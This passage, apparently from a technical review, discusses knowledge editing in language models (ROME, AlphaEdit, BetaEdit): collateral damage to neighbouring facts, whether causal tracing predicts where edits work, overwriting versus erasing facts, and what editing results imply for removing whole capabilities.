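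Even with BetaEdit, editing considerably reduced accuracy on facts neighbouring the edited ones. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 scored 57.4% on MMLU, compared with 60.1% after 300 edits, but its accuracy on CounterFact's neighbouring facts fell to 10.2%, from 21.8% before editing. On ZsRE, a second benchmark, accuracy on unrelated facts did not fall.

In a separate replication, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the original editing scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, each of their four models preferred the new answer in only 48% to 49% of cases. By 10,000, GPT-J had recovered to 98% and Llama 3 8B to 69%, while the other two had not recovered. The low scores at 5,000 edits may partly reflect a fault in the evaluation, since it is hard to see why thousands more edits would repair a model, and Liu and colleagues' GPT-J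 still scored 96% on a stricter test after 5,000. Suresh and Hariharan do not settle this question.

The decline in general ability is harder to dismiss. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a reading test. AlphaEdit also failed from the start on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose designs differ from those of the models it was built for. In Gemma-2, for example, a normalisation step after the MLP block rescales the edit's output, which AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for.

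### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, did far more to recover the answer than restoring attention outputs there. They concluded that those MLP blocks recall the facts.

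*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edit works best at the layer where tracing locates the fact. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

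In that comparison, there was little variation in editing success for tracing to explain, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues repeated it with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. The layer explained less of the variation in these tests, but tracing still never explained more than a further 3.2% beyond that.

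They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, an edit could succeed far from where the model stores the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which also suggests that facts are spread out. Localisation can still be useful for removal, because a developer who wants to delete every copy of a fact must also find the copies that an edit can safely ignore.

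### Overwriting and erasing

An edit can make the model give a new answer without erasing the old one from the weights, even in the edited layer. Suppose another wording of the question produces a key that has an overlap of 0.8 with k\* and used to retrieve the same old value. After the edit, that key retrieves 0.8 of the new value plus 0.2 of the old one, and the model may still give the new answer. Layers that the edit didn't touch keep everything they held. Training on wrong answers is also a form of overwriting, and it was one of the unlearning methods that failed Deeb and Roger's test on pretraining knowledge.

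Erasing a fact also lacks a clear target. A developer who overwrites a fact chooses the new answer and searches for a v\* that produces it. Erasing the fact instead requires the value the layer would have produced if the model had never learned it, which nobody knows without training such a model. Any other value may leave traces of the old answer or create a false one.

### From single facts to whole capabilities

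Editing failures are evidence of collateral damage, because the interference follows from the formula and appears in every model tested, but they are weak evidence that removing a capability is impossible. These editors change a few layers in small steps and must install a specific answer each time, often a false one that conflicts with related facts. A developer who removes a capability doesn't have to install anything, and can change the whole network at once while training it on R to repair the damage. A collapse after 5,000 edits also doesn't mean that the model lacked room, since 5,000 facts need only a tiny share of its capacity.

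Successful edits are also weak evidence that a capability can be removed. The standard benchmarks use short statements about separate subjects, each with its own key. When Liu and colleagues attached edits to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", many edits had similar keys. After 300 such edits to Llama 3, 54.7% succeeded, compared with 96.8% when the edits were attached to the subject's name. After 2,000, none succeeded and the model had collapsed. A skill such as finding flaws in software has no single subject whose key an editor could change, and the model uses it in contexts that share most of their words and concepts with ordinary programming.
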